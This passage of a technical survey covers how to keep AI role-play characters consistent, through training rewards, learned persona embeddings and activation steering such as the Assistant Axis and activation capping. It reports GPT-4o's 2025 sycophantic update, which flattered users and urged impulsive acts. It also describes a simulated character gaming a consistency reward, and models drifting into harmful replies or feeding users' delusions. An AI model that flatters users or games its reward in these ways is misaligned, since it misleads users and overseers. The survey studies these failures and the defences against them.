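Developers now train many models on checkable answers to improve their reasoning. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that this training weakens role-play as a side effect. They asked two models to solve maths problems as a kindergartener. A judge found the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 more childlike in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen3 32B, which had received this kind of training, more childlike in 33.0%.

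Their explanation is that the reward acts as a filter on style. If s is a style of answering, μ(s) the chance of a correct answer in that style, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, then training changes the probability of each style to

P_new(s) ∝ P_old(s) × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ(s)]

Suppose a model uses a textbook style half the time and a child's voice the other half, and solves a problem 60% of the time in the first and 30% in the second. With β at 0.5, the factors are 4.83 for the textbook style and 2.92 for the child's voice, so the child's voice falls from 50% of answers to 38%. The reward doesn't depend on style, but training on it favours whichever style goes with correct answers. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't separate style from reasoning this neatly.

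Their remedy, PerMix-RLVR, puts a randomly chosen persona in the system prompt of every training problem and does not change the reward. All versions in the table started from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the same school maths problems. The persona consistency scores come from PersonaGym. The stability score is accuracy with the worst persona divided by accuracy with the best, both measured on MATH500, a harder maths test.

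| Training | Persona consistency (1–5) | Stability across personas | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 0.619 | 42.5% |
| Checkable answers only | 3.06 | 0.675 | 46.8% |
| Imitating answers rewritten in character | 3.31 | 0.591 | 37.4% |
| PerMix-RLVR | 3.41 | 0.818 | 47.1% |

The model improved at both maths and role-play, although the training did not reward it for sounding like any persona. Practising under many personas apparently kept it from associating correct answers with a single voice. Ordinary training reduces role-play performance only slightly (0.13 points), but developers of reasoning models often train for much longer than this experiment did.

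### Ratings from users

A company with millions of users can collect feedback from them directly, as well as from judge models that stand in for people. The best-documented case of user feedback going wrong involves the default assistant persona. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT meant to improve the model's default personality. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

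The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the passages that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, OpenAI says the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total score, the honest reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60.

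OpenAI's early assessment, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was that changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because it had done well in trials with users. Like the reward, those trials measured whether people liked the replies, so they could miss the same problem.

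Platforms for invented characters could use other signals besides ratings. When a user regenerates a reply and continues from the second version, the platform gets a comparison between two replies to the same conversation, which is what preference training needs. But the user may have regenerated the first reply because it was too short, or just to see what else the character might say, and not because it was out of character. Platforms could also track whether users come back the next day. A single flattering reply is less likely to sway this signal than a rating, but the signal doesn't show which of a hundred replies brought the user back.

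None of these signals measures whether a character is still in character. A user tired of being snubbed may give Oskar a thumbs-up when he finally says something sweet, and enough such ratings would train him into the agreeable assistant he was meant not to be. After the rollback, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. For a companion character, this has benefits but also a risk, because a user who has come to depend on the character may also return every day and report being satisfied.

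### Reward hacking and justified change

A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy this way, as exploiting the quirks of the people who rate the replies. Consistency rewards have quirks too. One of Abdulhai and colleagues' example characters, a social work student from Chicago, gets a perfect prompt-to-line score for a conversation in which she says five times, in slightly different words, that food brings people together. Every line fits her profile, which mentions that she loves to cook. Training on this score gives a model no incentive to say anything else, and a safe remark from the profile is less likely to lower the score than a new detail like Oskar's dog.

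Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate ten conversations per role after training. The patient's conversations scored 35% for informativeness and 40% for adaptivity, compared with 72% for both in open conversation. Only the trained model was rated, so we can't tell whether the reward caused the patient's low scores, but a patient who clings to her symptoms would score much the same.

The reward can also penalize a character for changing when he should. In another example, Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes, brushes off the therapist four times. When she asks once more what he is afraid of, he admits he worries that people will find out he is not as put together as he pretends. The judge marks this line as out of character because it is too vulnerable. But the admission is a small success as therapy, and anyone training therapists would want a simulated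 patient who can respond to a good question.

The judge had little basis for deciding otherwise, because it sees only the profile and one line of the conversation under the prompt-to-line measure. It cannot tell whether a confession followed from the therapist's earlier work or came without any lead-up. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified shifts and treats identity as static.

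Showing the judge the whole conversation would make it more likely to accept Henry's confession, but also more likely to accept weak reasons for a change, such as the three kind remarks that precede the depressed patient's recovery. A more precise profile might settle some of these cases. If Henry's profile said that he opens up only after someone questions him patiently, and then only about work, the judge could accept his confession at line 5 and still reject it at line 1.

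## Personas stored as learned embeddings

A more precise profile for Henry requires someone who can describe his habits. Other methods learn a vector from a person's writing instead of relying on a written description. Researchers call such a vector a persona embedding when it represents a person or character and conditions the model's output.

### Speaker embeddings

Early chatbots trained on Twitter could contradict themselves within a few questions. One placed its home in Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England. As a remedy, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, v_i. They used an older, recurrent type of network, which carries a running state h from each word to the next. In simplified form,

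h_t = f(h_(t−1), e_t, v_i)

where e_t is the vector of the current word. Because v_i enters again at every word, it is as close to the last word of a reply as to the first.

Training adjusted each user's vector, together with the rest of the network, to make that user's real replies more probable. It used no labels for age or home town. Users who wrote alike ended up with similar vectors, which helped the model infer details a user had never stated. If a user sounded British but had never mentioned a country, the replies of users with similar vectors made "in the UK" a likely answer to a question about where they lived.

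The vectors reduced perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is effectively choosing between, from 47.2 to 42.2. Human judges also compared how models with and without the vectors answered related questions, such as which city and which country the speaker lived in. Excluding ties, they judged the model with vectors more consistent in 56.7% of cases. One simulated user lived in London, came from England and had studied business, however the questions were worded. Another lived in Jakarta, came from England, and had studied business in one answer and psychology in the next.

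Li and colleagues trained the whole network along with the vectors, which took about a month. Later methods such as LoRA freeze the model and learn only a small addition to it.

### Soft prompts and prefixes

A soft prompt is a short series of learned vectors placed before the word vectors of the input. They need not correspond to any words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, gave a frozen model the input

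[s_1, …, s_p, e(x_1), …, e(x_n)]

where the vectors e(x) come from the actual text and training adjusts only the vectors s. For a model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors contains just 20,480 numbers.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adds learned vectors, called a prefix, to every layer. Attention in each layer can use the prefix directly, whereas a soft prompt affects the upper layers only through the lower layers' outputs. A prefix has about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. Li and Liang suggested giving each user a separate prefix.

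Putting learned vectors in every layer, rather than only at the input, may help a little with personas. In *Attribute Controlled Dialogue Prompting*, Liu, Rashid and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to turn sentences about a user into such vectors, so that answers about landmarks would suit that user. In comparisons of single replies, judges thought the every-layer version reflected the user's persona better 29.3% of the time and the input-only version 21.3% of the time, and had no preference in the rest.

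*PersonaPKT* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate prefix for GPT-2, a small model, on each PersonaChat character's conversations. Some characters had fewer than six conversations, so each prefix started from a shared one trained on 754 other characters. When prefixes started from random numbers instead, the model produced poor text, such as a reply that said "i am a preacher" three times for a character whose father is a preacher. With the shared start, human raters scored consistency at 0.17 to 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, about the same as the 0.18 for a fine-tuned model that could read the written profile.

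### How Personality Latents learns a person's vector

Training a full prefix for every character is wasteful if similar characters need similar prefixes. Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, instead summarised each survey respondent's opinions in 16 numbers and trained one network to turn anyone's numbers into a prefix. In October 2026, Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, applied a similar design to people's own writing. They call each person's vector a latent, written z, and it has 128 numbers. A training step works like this:

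1. The program takes a person's latent, which starts out random, and one of their posts, x.
2. A small network called the adapter turns the latent into 24 vectors of the same size as word vectors.
3. The frozen language model, Qwen2.5-3B, receives these 24 vectors followed by an ordinary text prompt, t, and computes how probable the post is as a reply.
4. The program adjusts the latent and the adapter to make the post more probable.

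The posts come from a set of essays, a collection of Reddit comments, and a forum where people display their personality type. The writers had reported their type or taken a personality test, but the training program never uses this information.

The reconstruction loss for person i is

L_rec = −log p(x | t, z_i)

On its own, this loss has an easy way out. The adapter could produce the same 24 vectors for everyone, which would make the model write like a typical forum user. Every post would become more probable, and the latents would have no effect. The margin loss prevents this by trying the same post with the latent of another person, j:

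L_margin = max(0, m + N(x | z_i) − N(x | z_j))

Here N is the negative log-probability of the post, so lower is better, and m is 0.15. If the adapter ignores the latents, the two values of N are equal and the loss stays at 0.15. If N is 3.20 with the writer's own latent and 3.25 with the stranger's, the loss is 0.10. It would reach zero only if the stranger's value rose to at least 3.35. Another term penalizes large values in the latents, because the model writes worse text when a latent is far from those the adapter was trained on.

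New people have no latent yet, so a second network, the encoder, predicts one from up to 32 of their posts. It learns to do this by reproducing the latents that the program has found for the training group. In early experiments, having an encoder produce all the latents from the start worked no better than a standard statistical compression of the same posts. An optional refinement improves the encoder's prediction by adjusting the 128 numbers over 60 further steps to make the new person's posts more probable, while the adapter and the language model stay fixed. This takes about 30 seconds, after which the platform can store the result.

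### Results on 360 new people

Cho and Cheong tested the method on 360 people who were not in the training data, 120 from each collection. Given each person's latent, the model answered eight questions about everyday situations and twelve interview questions, such as what the person does in the first ten minutes of a party where they know only one guest. A scorer trained on other people's real posts then predicted the person's traits from the answers.

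Forum users had reported their type on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people along four either-or axes, such as introversion versus extraversion. The researchers report the AUC for these axes, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random person from one side above a random person from the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The other two collections have Big Five labels, which are high or low for the essay writers and continuous scores for the Reddit users.

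For the comparison, the researchers rebuilt two rival embedding methods with the same model and training budget. PPlug weights a person's posts according to the current question, and DEP describes how a person differs from similar people. The table shows the interview results.

| What the model received | MBTI (AUC) | Big Five, essays (AUC) | Big Five, Reddit (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined latent | 0.782 | 0.588 | 0.164 |
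| Encoder's latent, unrefined | 0.729 | 0.573 | 0.143 |
| PPlug | 0.632 | 0.589 | 0.208 |
| DEP | 0.643 | 0.595 | 0.156 |
| Five of the person's posts | 0.656 | 0.567 | 0.104 |
| Written list of predicted traits | 0.655 | 0.526 | 0.079 |
| Another person's latent | 0.468 | 0.513 | 0.034 |
| No information | 0.556 | 0.487 | −0.006 |

The method's lead on MBTI is large, but it is based on only 120 people, and much of it comes from refinement, which the other methods did not get. Without refinement, the method still led in the interviews, but on the everyday questions it scored 0.649, between PPlug's 0.661 and DEP's 0.634. On the Big Five, every method did poorly, and the other methods were slightly ahead in places.

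The scores may also reflect something other than personality. The encoder and the main scorer used the same model of writing style, so a latent that only copied style could have scored well. With a different text model behind the scorer, the refined latents dropped to 0.686 in the interviews. They still came first, but their lead over DEP was no longer significant. Cho and Cheong acknowledge that topic or vocabulary may affect the scores. This is a risk with the forum data, since people who display their type may also write about it. The method's best result is also on the MBTI, which has weaker scientific support than the Big Five.

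The row for another person's latent is a control, since adding any 24 vectors might change the model's answers in a way that raises the score, no matter whose they are. When the researchers shuffled the latents between people, the MBTI score fell to about chance, so the benefit depends on having the right person's latent.

They also tested whether a different model could use the same latents. They kept the latents and encoder fixed and trained only a new adapter for Llama 3.1 8B. The MBTI score was 0.592 with the right person's latent, 0.492 with another person's and 0.451 with none. Some information carried over, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain over another person's latent runs from 0.002 to 0.198. On introversion and extraversion, another person's latent scored higher than the right person's, at 0.580 against 0.529.

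### FATE-5 and the five trait scores

Someone designing a new character has no posts to learn from. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, October 2026) starts instead from scores that a developer can choose, one from 0 to 100 for each Big Five trait. A small network turns the five scores into a soft prompt of 64 vectors for a frozen model.

This network learns from about 46,000 replies labelled with trait scores, which the model has to make more probable, and from questionnaires. For the questionnaires, the program generates a random profile and calculates how a person with that profile would answer. If the extraversion target is 75, the answer to "is talkative" on a scale from 1 to 5 is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, and the answer to a reversed item such as "is reserved" is 5 − 4 × 0.75 = 2. The network then learns to make the model give these answers.

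The soft prompt made traits easier to recognise but conversation less natural, so a second stage trains a LoRA adapter by direct preference optimisation. The model writes five candidate replies, and a judge model rates how natural each one is and which trait scores it suggests. Each reply gets the reward

r = naturalness − λ × (distance between the suggested and target scores)

and the best and worst replies form a training pair.

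To test the result, the researchers had two agents with different random profiles talk for ten turns. Judges then said which agent showed more of a given trait, which they would get right 50% of the time by guessing. They also rated the dialogue's naturalness from 0 to 100. The comparison included activation steering and a written prompt containing the scores. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

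| Method | Trait recognised, judge models | Naturalness, judge models | Trait recognised, people | Naturalness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scores | 63.7% | 39.4 | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Activation steering | 77.3% | 2.6 | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| FATE-5 | 75.3% | 43.0 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

FATE-5 made traits about as recognisable as steering did, but without ruining the dialogue. Its advantage over a written prompt is less certain. People saw only ten dialogues per method and found those from the written prompt more natural. With Gemma 2 9B, the judge models also scored the written prompt higher, at 54.1 against 39.1 for FATE-5.

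Cho and colleagues also gave the models two questionnaires not used in training. Across three models, FATE-5's typical error was 8.9 to 12.4 points, compared with 18.0 to 25.4 for written scores. Always choosing the middle answer would give an error of 28.9. The comparison favours FATE-5 because it was the only method trained on questionnaires. But that training also affected conversation. Without it, judge models recognised the right trait in conversation only 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance.

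### Vectors compared with written profiles

A latent can capture habits that nobody would think to write down, such as how a person ends a story, but it is less suited to facts. The trait scorers in *Personality Latents* could not show whether the model could recall the name of someone's dog, and 128 numbers trained to predict a whole set of posts may not retain a name that appears in one of them. Oskar has also never posted anything, so a developer would have to write his posts or generate them from a profile, and the latent could then hardly be better than that profile. FATE-5 avoids this problem but captures much less, since any two characters with the same five scores get the same soft prompt.

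Vectors are also hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues looked for the words closest to each vector in their soft prompts and found sensible groups, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the words did not form an instruction when read in sequence. Cho and Cheong found a direction among the latents for each MBTI axis, much as *The Assistant Axis* did for assistant-like characters in a model's activations. But none of the ten main directions in which people's latents differed was significantly related to an MBTI axis, so most of what a latent stores is still unknown. If Oskar sounds too friendly, his creator can look for the cause by reading a written profile, but can't do the same with a list of 128 numbers.

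Facts are also easier to edit in text. When Pelle moves to the doormat, the creator changes one line. With a latent, the creator would have to add posts about the doormat and run the refinement again, which might change Oskar's manner too. FATE-5's scores are easy to change, but they can't record where Pelle is. As with trained weights, it makes sense to keep such facts in text.

Unlike a written profile, a latent needs a new adapter for each model and direct access to the model's input vectors, which ordinary chat interfaces don't provide. But it saves space, because its 24 vectors take up no more room than 24 tokens, while a 1,000-word profile takes up well over 1,000 tokens.

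Researchers disagree about whether learned embeddings protect privacy. Han and colleagues argue that learned prefixes protect users because the system needs no written description of them. Cho and Cheong warn that a latent retains part of a person's style and could help someone impersonate or profile that person. For this reason, they released no latents of real people. Their warning is more convincing, since anyone who has the model and the adapter can use a vector without being able to read it.

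### Are learned personas stable in long conversations?

None of these experiments shows whether a learned persona lasts. *Personality Latents* used answers of at most 120 tokens to a fixed set of questions. In *FATE-5*, the agents talked for ten turns but saw only the six most recent messages, so the soft prompt was never far from the text being generated. The judges also rated each dialogue as a whole, which would hide a trait that faded during the conversation.

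*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) presents QuirkyMind, a method for preserving opinions that don't fit a person's type, such as a climate activist's opposition to phasing out coal. QuirkyMind gives the model a written backstory and soft-prompt vectors computed from a summary of that backstory. The system is trained on simulated conversations made up of survey questions. At each turn, one loss pulls the model's internal state towards the person's real answer and away from the other options, and another trains the soft prompt to make the real answer more probable.

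Llama 3.1 8B predicted 28.8% of people's survey answers correctly with no earlier turns, 30.2% with one and 40.7% with several. Accuracy would have fallen if the persona had faded, but each turn in this set-up gives the system more evidence about the person, so it works rather like a reminder. A long conversation about an unrelated topic, such as shortbread, would not provide that evidence. Results also varied by topic, with accuracy rising from 13.8% to 48.4% on politics but falling from 19.2% to 18.5% on religion, although the paper lists religion among the areas with the largest gains.

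A soft prompt also sits at the start of the context, so it should be open to the same attention decay as a written system prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, make this argument for prefixes. The learned vectors and the conversation share one softmax, so the output of an attention head is

a = (1 − α) × a_conversation + α × a_prefix

where α is the prefix's share of the attention. If each of 24 learned vectors attracted as much attention as an ordinary token, α would be 2.3% after 1,000 tokens of conversation and 0.12% after 20,000. Training can produce vectors that attract far more attention than words do. If each attracted 50 times as much, α would be 55% after 1,000 tokens, but it would still fall to 6% after 20,000. A strong soft prompt may therefore fade later than a written one, but the formula gives no reason to expect it not to fade.

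Wang and colleagues propose taking the prefix out of the softmax and adding its contribution separately:

a = a_conversation + φ(q) × M

Here q is the query vector for the current position, φ is a fixed function, and M is a learned matrix that replaces the prefix. The added term doesn't shrink as the conversation grows. In this respect the method resembles the 2016 speaker embeddings, which entered the network again at every word. Wang and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as mathematics, not on personas.

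Even a vector whose contribution never shrinks competes with the transcript for influence over the reply, as trained weights do. The shuffled-person control could show how much the vector still matters late in a conversation. At round 100, a researcher would regenerate the next reply with the same history but another character's vector in place of Oskar's. If judges could not tell the two replies apart, the vector would no longer have a noticeable effect, and any remaining trace of Oskar's persona would come from the history.

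## Reading and steering personas in the model's activations

Researchers can also look for a persona in the model's activations and change it there while the model writes, without adding a soft prompt to the input. This works because many traits correspond roughly to a direction in activation space. The more a reply shows the trait, the further its activations lie in that direction. Chen and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a general method and called such a direction a persona vector.

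### From contrasting prompts to a vector

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used the recipe to find altruism in Qwen2.5-7B. Another model wrote 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each one under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other less than 50. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer and subtracted one group's average from the other's:

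v = average(altruistic answers) − average(self-interested answers)

Both groups answer the same dilemmas, so anything the activations encode about the dilemmas' topics, such as charity or coworkers, mostly cancels out. The program computes a vector for every layer, and Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of 28, where the effects were stable.

Suppose Oskar's model had only two activations per token instead of several thousand. His dry replies average (3, 1) and his gushing ones (1, 2), so the vector for dryness is (2, −1). To monitor him, a program projects the activations h of each new reply onto the vector:

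s = (h · v) / |v|

A reply in round 5 with activations (2, 2) scores 0.89, and a reply in round 60 with (1, 3) scores −0.45, so Oskar has become less dry. The program needs neither a judge model nor a probe question to notice this. To steer him, it adds a multiple of the vector at every token:

h′ = h + β × v

With β = 1, the activations from round 60 become (3, 2) and score 1.79. The program adds the same amount in round 100 as in round 1.

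Steering changed what Qwen did as well as how it talked. In the Dictator Game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another. Qwen gave an average of $15 without steering and up to $55 with β = 3. Steering away from altruism had weaker and less predictable effects, and beyond β = −2 the model became more generous again in two of the games. Selfishness may therefore have its own direction instead of being the opposite of altruism. If the same is true of warmth, subtracting it from Oskar might not make him gruff.

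Steering can also make a model's words inconsistent with its choices. A vector for forgiveness made Qwen sound more forgiving towards a partner who had betrayed it, but Qwen then trusted that partner with less money. At extreme settings, its reasoning stopped matching its decisions, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, Lu and colleagues used a similar method to map whole characters. They tested three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on 275 roles that included an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, which gave 1,200 replies. A judge model removed the replies that were not in character, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest to get a vector for the role.

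They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The other directions differed more between models.

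The default assistant persona lay close to the consultants' end of this direction. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearest end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the other leading directions. The assistant is thus a fairly average character except in how assistant-like it is. Lu and colleagues wanted a direction that other researchers could compute for any model, so they subtracted the average vector for fully role-played replies from the average vector for default replies and called the result the Assistant Axis.

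Steering along this axis changed how readily the models took on a role. When told to be a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, a language model. Steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it called itself C-17 and talked about praying to the god of the code. Llama and Gemma also became mystical and theatrical at extreme settings. Steering a model to the far end of the axis is therefore not a useful way to make it play Oskar, who is unlike the assistant but not a mystic.

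### Which conversations move the model

Lu and colleagues next had a stronger model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. For each pairing of models, they ran 100 conversations on each of four topics: coding, writing, personal problems and the nature of AI. The models under test had no system prompt, so any movement along the axis was away from the default assistant persona.

The models drifted only slightly in coding and writing conversations, staying in the assistant's usual range, but drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical ones. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept a model close to the assistant persona. Emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular author's voice moved it away.

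The coding result may be compatible with the change of manner that Ding and colleagues found in coding sessions. Their sessions were far longer, and they scored answers to questions about taste and feeling, whereas the coding result comes from the activations behind ordinary coding replies. A model could stay close to the assistant persona while it fixes a bug and still name a favourite programming language when asked.

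Distance from the assistant also predicts harmful answers. In a separate test, the first message assigned Qwen a role and the second contained a harmful question. The further Qwen's first reply lay from the assistant, the more often its second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. First replies near the assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The character also matters. An angel and a demon lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

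### Is the drift gradual?

The researchers turned each user message into an embedding and used it to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The prediction was good, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. The same embedding predicted the change from the previous reply poorly, with an R² of 0.10. These results suggest that the models do not drift steadily away from the assistant in these conversations, although Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, describes them that way.

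The user's latest message predicted the model's position better than it predicted the change from the previous position. This suggests that the model takes up a position to suit what the user has just written, rather than moving a step further with each message. A therapy-like conversation would then move the model away from the assistant persona because the user's messages become more personal, and a practical question should bring it back. This happened in one conversation where Qwen began as a dealer in inside information. After several requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

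The figure of 0.10 is compatible with the latest message having a large effect. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variation in the model's position, the rest is random, and the previous position has no direct effect. If the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5, the latest message will explain only about 12% of the change in position, because the change also depends on the previous message and on the random variation in both positions.

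The results also don't rule out gradual drift. A user may write a more intimate message because the model's last reply was intimate, so the message partly reflects the history, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Putting the same user message after several different histories would separate the effect of the message from that of the history. The study's smooth curves are also averages over many conversations, and the average would still decline smoothly if each conversation changed abruptly at a different point.

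Whether drift is gradual may depend on the model. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. They found features in Gemma 3 4B that switch on when the model speaks as a character or tells a story. One was active in only 4.3% of the default assistant's samples, but in at least 97.5% of those for a janitor, a robot and a dog. When it was active for the assistant, the user was often expressing stress or anger, and the replies sometimes included stage directions. In emotional conversations, Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

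### Activation capping

Steering a model towards the assistant all the time can reduce its abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore intervene only when the activations leave the normal range, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If a token's activations have a projection h · v of 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If v had a length of 2 instead of 1, adding 3v in the first case would raise h · v by 3 × 2² = 12, to 14 instead of 5.

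Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the floor at about the assistant's typical value. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to draw out harmful answers, the rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary). The models lost no measurable ability on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat better than a fresh test would give.

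They also replayed a few conversations in which an uncapped model had supported a simulated user's delusions or encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from other people. With capping, the models remained sympathetic but were more measured about the user's beliefs and suggested contact with others. The user's messages were the same in both versions, but a real user would have reacted to the different replies.

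### When the character is supposed to be someone else

The developer wants an assistant that has begun to feed a user's delusions to return to its default, but the same return would be reversion for Oskar. The axis is the difference between the average default reply and the average reply in character, so replies in character are by definition lower on it on average. A floor at the assistant's typical value would therefore move most of them towards the assistant.

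Experiments on immersion suggest how a fading character might sound. When Danilov and colleagues suppressed the two clearest immersion features in Gemma, the characters became simpler and the replies often opened with an assistant's preamble, as if an assistant were trying to portray the character. They also found that much of the assistant is present in a role-played character from the start. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for each of their four characters, including the dog. Amplifying certain other features brought the assistant back even after a character had begun to speak. When a character fades, its own features may therefore be weakening while the assistant's remain.

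Capping would probably not remove Oskar completely. In the conversation about inside information, the capped model still accepted its role but suggested legal alternatives or refused. A capped Oskar might keep talking about ferries, but more politely. None of the ability tests involved role-play, so the finding that capping does not reduce the model's abilities does not extend to playing characters.

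The same formula could keep the model in character as Oskar if v pointed towards him. A developer would first need many replies that are reliably in character, since a vector made from replies where Oskar fades would carry that fading too. If the developer then subtracts only the assistant's replies, much of the vector will represent not being the assistant, which is also true of the ghost and the leviathan. Subtracting the replies of other gruff old men would isolate more of what is particular to Oskar.

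He would also need a ceiling, or stronger steering could turn him into a caricature. Replacing min with max in the formula sets a ceiling, and the floor and ceiling together define a range. That range would have to be wide enough for the evening with the widow, when he should be gentler than usual.

A simpler option would be to set a ceiling on the Assistant Axis itself. This would stop Oskar from becoming the assistant, but he could still become some other character, and the model would stay in the region where harmful answers are more common. Lu and colleagues tested only a floor, which protects the assistant persona.

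### Combining traits

A developer could instead build Oskar from several trait vectors, such as one for dryness and one for impatience. These vectors are unlikely to be independent. If they have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving the activations 3 units towards dryness also moves them 1.5 units towards impatience.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the broadest test of such vectors so far, covering 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. Qwen had 24 natural and 28 steerable traits, while gpt-oss had 29 natural and 18 steerable. Most of the others resisted the method, in some cases because the model refused to write the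 examples needed to build the vector.

The natural traits were mostly those of a good assistant, such as empathy, patience towards a pupil and all nine traits related to carrying out tasks. Steering worked best on behaviour that training discourages or leaves unused, including exaggeration, sarcasm and impoliteness. This suggests that a vector could help make Oskar gruff but would do less to make an assistant more patient, because there is little patience left to add.

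The researchers then steered Qwen with all 171 possible pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one overrode the other in 67, and both weakened in the remaining 40. All 40 failures were pairs of steerable traits, and a character like Oskar consists mostly of such traits. However, the researchers applied both vectors at maximum strength in a single layer, and gentler settings might combine better. gpt-oss also judged all the replies, including its own, and there was no control with random vectors to measure how much of an effect comes from simply disturbing the network.

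### Vectors used during training

Steering requires access to the model's internals for every reply, and in the Open Character Training experiments it also produced less coherent characters than training did. A developer can avoid both problems by using the steering vector only while training the model.

To keep a model from learning a bad trait in its training data, Chen and colleagues proposed adding the vector for that trait to the model's activations during training and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training pushes the weights less towards producing it. This could help if Oskar's training dialogues might otherwise make the model contemptuous of everyone.

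Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B with openly malicious training data. The model scored 91.7 out of 100 for malice after ordinary training and 33.3 after training with the vector added. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place. They also found that the training signal along the vector normally pushed the activations towards malice, but pushed them away from it when the vector was added. This reversal explains why the method could also reduce malice that a model had already learned. It only partly explains the protection, because removing this component of the signal weakened the protection but did not eliminate it.

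The protection also blocked some harmless learning. When every malicious example was in capital letters, an unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, while the protected model wrote 50.8%. If the dialogues teach contempt and dryness together, preventing the contempt might also weaken the dryness.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, use steering for the opposite purpose, to teach a behaviour that the model hardly ever shows. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model actually writes. If it almost never writes a curt reply as Oskar, there is nothing to reward. VSPO (vector-steered policy optimisation) therefore has the model write a group of answers with different amounts of steering, such as β = −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, and gives each the reward

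r = r₀ + α × β

Here r₀ is the score for the task and α sets how much the behaviour counts. If a correct answer is worth 1 and α is 0.5, a correct answer steered at 0.3 gets 1.15, a correct one steered at −0.3 gets 0.85, and a wrong one steered at 0.3 gets 0.15. The program then trains the unsteered model with GRPO to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. After training, the model shows the behaviour without the vector.

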